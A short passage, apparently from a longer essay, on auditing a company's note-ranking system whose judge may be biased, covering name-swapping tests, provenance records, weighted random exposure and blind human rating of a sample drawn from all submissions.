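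Some of the other measures still work. Swapping the authors' names can reveal a label effect, and comparing exposure with the available notes can show which author the ranking favours. Provenance records and snapshots let the company undo changes. Random exposure with weighting prevents early votes from compounding, even if all the votes come from a biased judge.

The company also needs people to rate a sample of notes without seeing the author or the judge's score, because none of these measures shows which apology is better. If the raters have time for only 50 notes a month, the company should draw the sample from everything submitted, including notes the judge rejected. A sample of only accepted notes could reveal false passes, but not good notes by engineers that the judge rejected.
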